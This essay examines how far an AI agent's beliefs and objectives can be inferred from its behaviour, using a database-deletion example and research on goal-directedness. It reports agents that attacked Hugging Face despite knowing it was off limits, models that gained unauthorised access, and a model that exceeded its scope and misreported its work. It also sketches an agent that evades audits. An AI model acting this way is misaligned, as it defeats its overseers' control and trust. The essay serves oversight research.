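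The investigators also had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. OpenAI chose the dates, could redact non-public information, and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. These constraints affect conclusions about the agents' exact motives more than the finding that they knew Hugging Face was out of bounds, which several of them stated outright.

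Anthropic and AISI both ran the tests they report on. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it published details that count against its models and said it was arranging an outside review. The incidents are also a selected sample. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported the six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These would not include a model that noticed it was on the real internet and withdrew immediately, so they can't show how often models recognise in time where they are.

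The most important belief in the Hugging Face case was the agents' belief that the scorer reads transcripts. Researchers could test whether it drove the agents' search for information about the scorer by rerunning ExploitGym in a properly sealed environment. They would truthfully tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag and leave the others with the original belief. If that belief drove the search, the informed agents should submit their flags and stop. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, and the investigators couldn't query it, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still available for this test.

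## What understanding implies for trust in an agent's objectives

Several of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Explaining the boundary again would hardly have helped, because they already knew it. Evidence that an agent understands its surroundings is therefore not enough to show that we can trust its objective. Evidence about the objective is harder to get, because many combinations of beliefs and objectives can produce the same action.

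### One deletion, many explanations

*General agents contain world models* points out that inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour also requires knowing its world model, which a database log doesn't contain. Suppose the agent told to remove inactive customers runs the one-line deletion, and it cascades to invoices that the company had to keep. The log would look the same whether the agent wanted to protect the invoices but didn't foresee the cascade, or foresaw it and didn't care.

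A longer log would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows everything the agent would do. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe a policy $\pi$ as the product of a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour if

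$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. This is trivially true because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They argue that the simplest explanations of any policy include these:

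- The agent wants nothing, and would follow the same policy whatever it wanted.
- The agent values exactly the actions it takes, and always takes the one it values most.
- The agent dislikes exactly the actions it takes, and always takes the one it values least.

A realistic account of why an agent deletes invoices includes an aim, some false beliefs and occasional lapses. It takes a longer program to describe than the absurd-sounding account that the agent deletes invoices because it hates deleting them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any realistic account has a rival of similar length in which the agent wants the exact opposite. Their argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

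Observers therefore have to assume something about how an agent turns aims into actions. People make such assumptions about each other, which is why nobody concludes that a colleague who trips on the stairs wanted to fall. For a software agent, a reasonable assumption is that it acts fairly sensibly on what it believes. The observer then needs to know what the agent believed about the cascade, which a test of understanding can help establish.

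In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers gave agents 36 profiles that combined motivations with belief systems, and trained classifiers to identify the profiles from behaviour in 17,400 episodes. The classifiers identified motivations with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, choosing from a fixed list that the researchers had written. They were much worse at belief systems, so they got the whole profile right only 34 percent of the time. A company investigating a deletion has no such list of motivations, and the agent's real motive may be one the company hasn't thought of.

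### Four cases for the missing invoices

The company's aim includes keeping every invoice for seven years. An agent that deleted protected invoices may or may not have understood that deleting customers also deletes their invoices, and it may or may not have shared the company's aim. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what it will do with the next batch of customers once it knows about the cascade.

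| Understood the cascade | Shared the aim | Next batch, after learning of the cascade | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The news changes nothing. It repeats the deletion only if whatever else went wrong is still wrong. | Find the other cause, such as a policy file it never opened. |
| No | Yes | It stops, reports the earlier loss and proposes closing the accounts instead. | Show it the full schema and have it predict the effects of each deletion. |
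| Yes | No | It deletes again. | Remove its permission to delete, and correct the objective through instructions or training. |
| No | No | It deletes again, perhaps in a way that hides the loss. | Restrict its permissions and correct the objective before teaching it more about the schema. |

An agent that understood the cascade and shared the aim would rarely have deleted the invoices, though it could have if it thought the accountants had their own copy. It is harder to tell whether an agent that did delete them didn't understand the cascade or didn't share the aim.

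A tester can run the agent on copies of the database and, in half the runs, include a schema comment saying that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's invoices. If the agent deletes protected invoices in 90 percent of runs without the comment and 5 percent of runs with it, ignorance of the cascade was almost certainly the problem. If the rate is 90 percent either way, the agent probably wasn't trying to keep the invoices, and a quiz can show whether it knew about the cascade even without the comment.

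The information should be in the schema, not in a message from the manager. The agent would also learn from a message that somebody is watching and cares about the invoices, and an agent with some other aim might stop for that reason alone.

The wrong remedy can do harm. If developers penalise an agent in training for losses it didn't foresee, it may learn to avoid all deletions, even of temporary test data. Teaching an agent about foreign keys won't give it the goal of preserving invoices, and may help it get around the company's safeguards. Changing the key to RESTRICT would stop the cascade in all four cases. To protect the invoices fully, the company would also have to remove the agent's permissions to delete them directly and to change the key back.

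The table doesn't distinguish a wrong objective from a misunderstood instruction. If the manager wanted the customers taken off a mailing list, an agent that knowingly erased their invoices may only have misunderstood the request. Before concluding that an agent has the wrong objective, the tester should tell it what the manager wanted and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Whether there is an objective to trust

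Someone persuaded by Searle could object that an agent that understands nothing isn't trying to do anything. On this view, we should measure how often an agent fails without asking what it wants, as we do with a nightly script. Even Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), who measure how strongly models pursue goals in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, suggest that perhaps language models "aren't best understood as agents at all".

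This view usefully discourages people from reading motives into a log. A failure rate may be all a company needs if the agent does the same job every day on the same database. But the rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Suppose an agent deletes protected invoices in 1 percent of runs, and these are the runs that nobody monitors. That figure would badly understate the risk if monitoring failed for a week. A hypothesis about the agent's objective could have led the company to vary the monitoring and compare the deletion rates.

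Such a hypothesis doesn't require the agent to understand anything. A thermostat has an objective in the functional sense without understanding heat. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about what an agent really wants than against predictions of how its behaviour will change with its circumstances.

### Beliefs and goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever their actual mental processes. The stance also supplies the assumption that Armstrong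 and Mindermann found missing, namely that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to language models makes their answers predictable. It uses three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a hidden-role game is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each kind of problem, each model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. Some prompts called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

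The researchers then tried to summarise all of a model's answers about a case with one number, $z$, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. They assumed that the probability of a "yes" decision depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each prompt. The researchers inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how well they ranked cases, where guessing scores 0.5. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate on kinds of decisions and problems that the researchers had left out when fitting the constants.

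This is good evidence for attributing beliefs to capable models on questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because the prompts told the models what to decide and often gave the consequences of each mistake. An agent that chooses its own steps over several hours may be pursuing a goal that isn't in its prompt.

Successful prediction in familiar conditions may also fail to carry over to new ones. Bellot and colleagues show this with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows that it wants the best outcome for patients and has correctly learned how each treatment works in the present population. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen, and their example implies these rates of good outcomes:

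| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses B for present patients under both models. For patients on the second drug, it would choose B under the first model and A under the second. The observer can't tell which model it has. If $z$ now stands for the blood pressure that the drug produces, the observer can be sure that the AI will prefer B only if

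$$P_B(z, \text{good}) + P_A(z, \text{bad}) > 1,$$

where each term is the share of present patients on that treatment with that blood pressure and that outcome. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Only 40 percent of present patients have that blood pressure, so neither term can exceed 0.4, and no set of outcomes could have made the sum large enough.

A company that has watched an agent work on one schema can't be sure what it will do when the schema changes. Even if its objective stays the same, the agent may do something unexpected because its world model differs from ours in a way that didn't matter before. Perturbation tests reduce this uncertainty by changing the schema deliberately and asking the agent what will happen. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't establish whether an AI regards its own decisions as harmful or fair, which is often what investigators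 most want to know.

### Knowing what people want without being moved by it

A natural argument that understanding makes agents safer is that many failures come from taking instructions too literally. An agent that knows why companies keep invoices can see that the manager never wanted them destroyed. On this view, an agent clever enough to be dangerous could also notice that it had misread its instructions.

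The reply is that an agent can notice what people want without being moved to act on it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In 2012 Nick Bostrom defended a related claim about machines, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A con artist has to understand well what his victim wants, and he uses that understanding against her. An agent whose goal is to get its task marked as done could likewise know that the manager wants the invoices kept, and treat this only as a fact about what she will check.

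Some philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong must be at least somewhat moved to avoid it. Even if they are right, the argument from understanding still fails, because an agent can know that the manager wants the invoices kept, which is a fact about her, without judging that it ought to keep them.

Understanding also makes an agent with the wrong objective more effective. An agent whose only objective is to delete the customer records, but which doesn't understand the schema, will fail when a RESTRICT key blocks the deletion. If it understands the schema, it can delete the invoices first, and if it also understands the audit, it can choose invoices that the auditors are unlikely to check. But if the agent's objective is to do what the manager meant, the same knowledge prevents mistakes.

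The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show how often understanding occurs without good aims. Training might produce the two together, for example by rewarding models for working out what people meant and then doing it. *BASIS* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training does this reliably. It tests agents on requests in which the user believes something false, so following the request faithfully may not serve the user's goal. The agents recognised the problem and adapted their actions in only 19.1 percent of the cases with flawed instructions. Because that figure counts only cases where agents did both, it doesn't show how often an agent noticed the mistake but carried on.

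### Measuring the pursuit of a goal apart from ability

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be making full use of it. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They score it as

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

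where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the agent would get by making full use of its abilities. A weak agent can score 1 by doing its best.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. The model can measure a block any number of times, and the average of 16 readings is four times as precise as a single one. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the full task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17.5 and the model's real towers 16.5. Its goal-directedness would be (16.5 − 15)/(17.5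 − 15), or 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and the length of the text didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Urging one of the models to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it should have achieved by fully using its abilities.

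Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when it had nothing else to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. The results are too old to describe current agents, but a tester could still use the method on the customer database. The tester would ask an agent only what a deletion would do and see whether it discovers the cascade, then tell it to remove customers and see whether it checks for the cascade.

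A high score would not show that the agent's objective is safe, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. An agent fully directed at the goal "remove inactive customers" might be the most thorough at removing them. A low score might reflect a competing objective, such as finishing quickly, which developers may have trained into the model.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a model's activations as another way to separate errors of belief from errors of aim. GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids of 7 to 15 squares a side to reach a goal, and made wrong moves even though the text showed it the whole grid. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. They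 conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

That percentage is only a rough guide. Averaged over grid sizes, 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the reconstructed one, though its moves should fit the reconstruction better if that were exactly what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their method loses the model's uncertainty by picking a single square for the agent and another for the goal. A wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance, particularly in open grids, where several routes are equally short. The reconstruction explained 88.4 percent of wrong moves in fairly open grids and 37.4 percent in mazes.

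Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to aims. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. But the model may have believed that the key would be useful. As with the invoices, a tester could tell the model that the key does nothing and see whether it still takes a detour to get it.

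### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in evaluations of both behaviours.

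Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

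In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the model seems to have become more goal-directed towards the tasks users gave it, but less attentive to the limits on how it should do them. This fits the view that an agent can be capable without having acceptable aims. But it is one comparison between two models, and the press reports give no figures from the internal tests and no indication of whether the model recognised the limits it crossed. Clearer information about permissions might help if it didn't recognise them, but if it did, OpenAI would have to change how much weight the model gives them.

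Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that a model can recognize a boundary and still cross it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cyberattack exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, describing a boundary again is unlikely to help much if the agent has already identified it and found reasons to ignore it.

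### What a test of understanding allows a company to conclude

If an agent passes a well-designed set of tests on the customer database, the company has good reason to trust its predictions about deletions on similar schemas. A manager could ask what a command would remove and use the answer to decide whether to approve it. But an agent that has shown it can predict the loss of the invoices might still leave them out of its answer if its objective were to get the command approved. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble with reporting its own work makes this a practical concern, so for important commands the company should also run the deletion on a copy and compare the result with the agent's answer.

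Passing functional tests also makes an agent's later failures easier to diagnose. Suppose that, of 100 harmful deletions by untested agents, 80 come from ignorance of the schema and 20 from a wrong aim. If using only agents that pass prevents nine tenths of the failures from ignorance, 8 of those remain, along with the 20 from a wrong aim. Wrong aims then account for 71 percent of harmful deletions, although they are no more common than before. An investigator who finds that a well-tested agent has deleted protected invoices should therefore check its instructions and objective early, and not assume that it misread a foreign key.

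A pass alone doesn't support any conclusion about the agent's aims. To learn about those, the tester needs situations in which the agent knows the consequences and different objectives call for different actions. For example, the company could mark the task as complete only when every inactive customer is deleted, while the retention rule still protects some of their invoices. An agent that has already predicted the cascade must then knowingly leave the task incomplete or break the rule. If it hasn't shown that it can predict the cascade, the tester can't tell whether a deletion reflects its aim or its ignorance. One such choice would still fit many objectives, so the tester would need to repeat the trial with different rules, rewards and levels of monitoring.
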